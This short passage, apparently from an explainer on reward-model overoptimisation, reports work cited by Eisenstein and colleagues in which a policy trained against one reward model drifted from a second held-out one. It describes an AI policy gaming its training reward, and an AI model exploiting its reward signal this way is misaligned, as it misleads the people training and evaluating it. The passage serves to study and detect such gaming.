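A developer can also check the policy with a second reward model that was not used to train it. Eisenstein and colleagues report that Bai and colleagues (2022), at Anthropic, trained two reward models on separate parts of their preference data and optimised a policy against one of them. Scores rose on both, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that the gap understated the problem, because both reward models came from language models with the same pretraining data.
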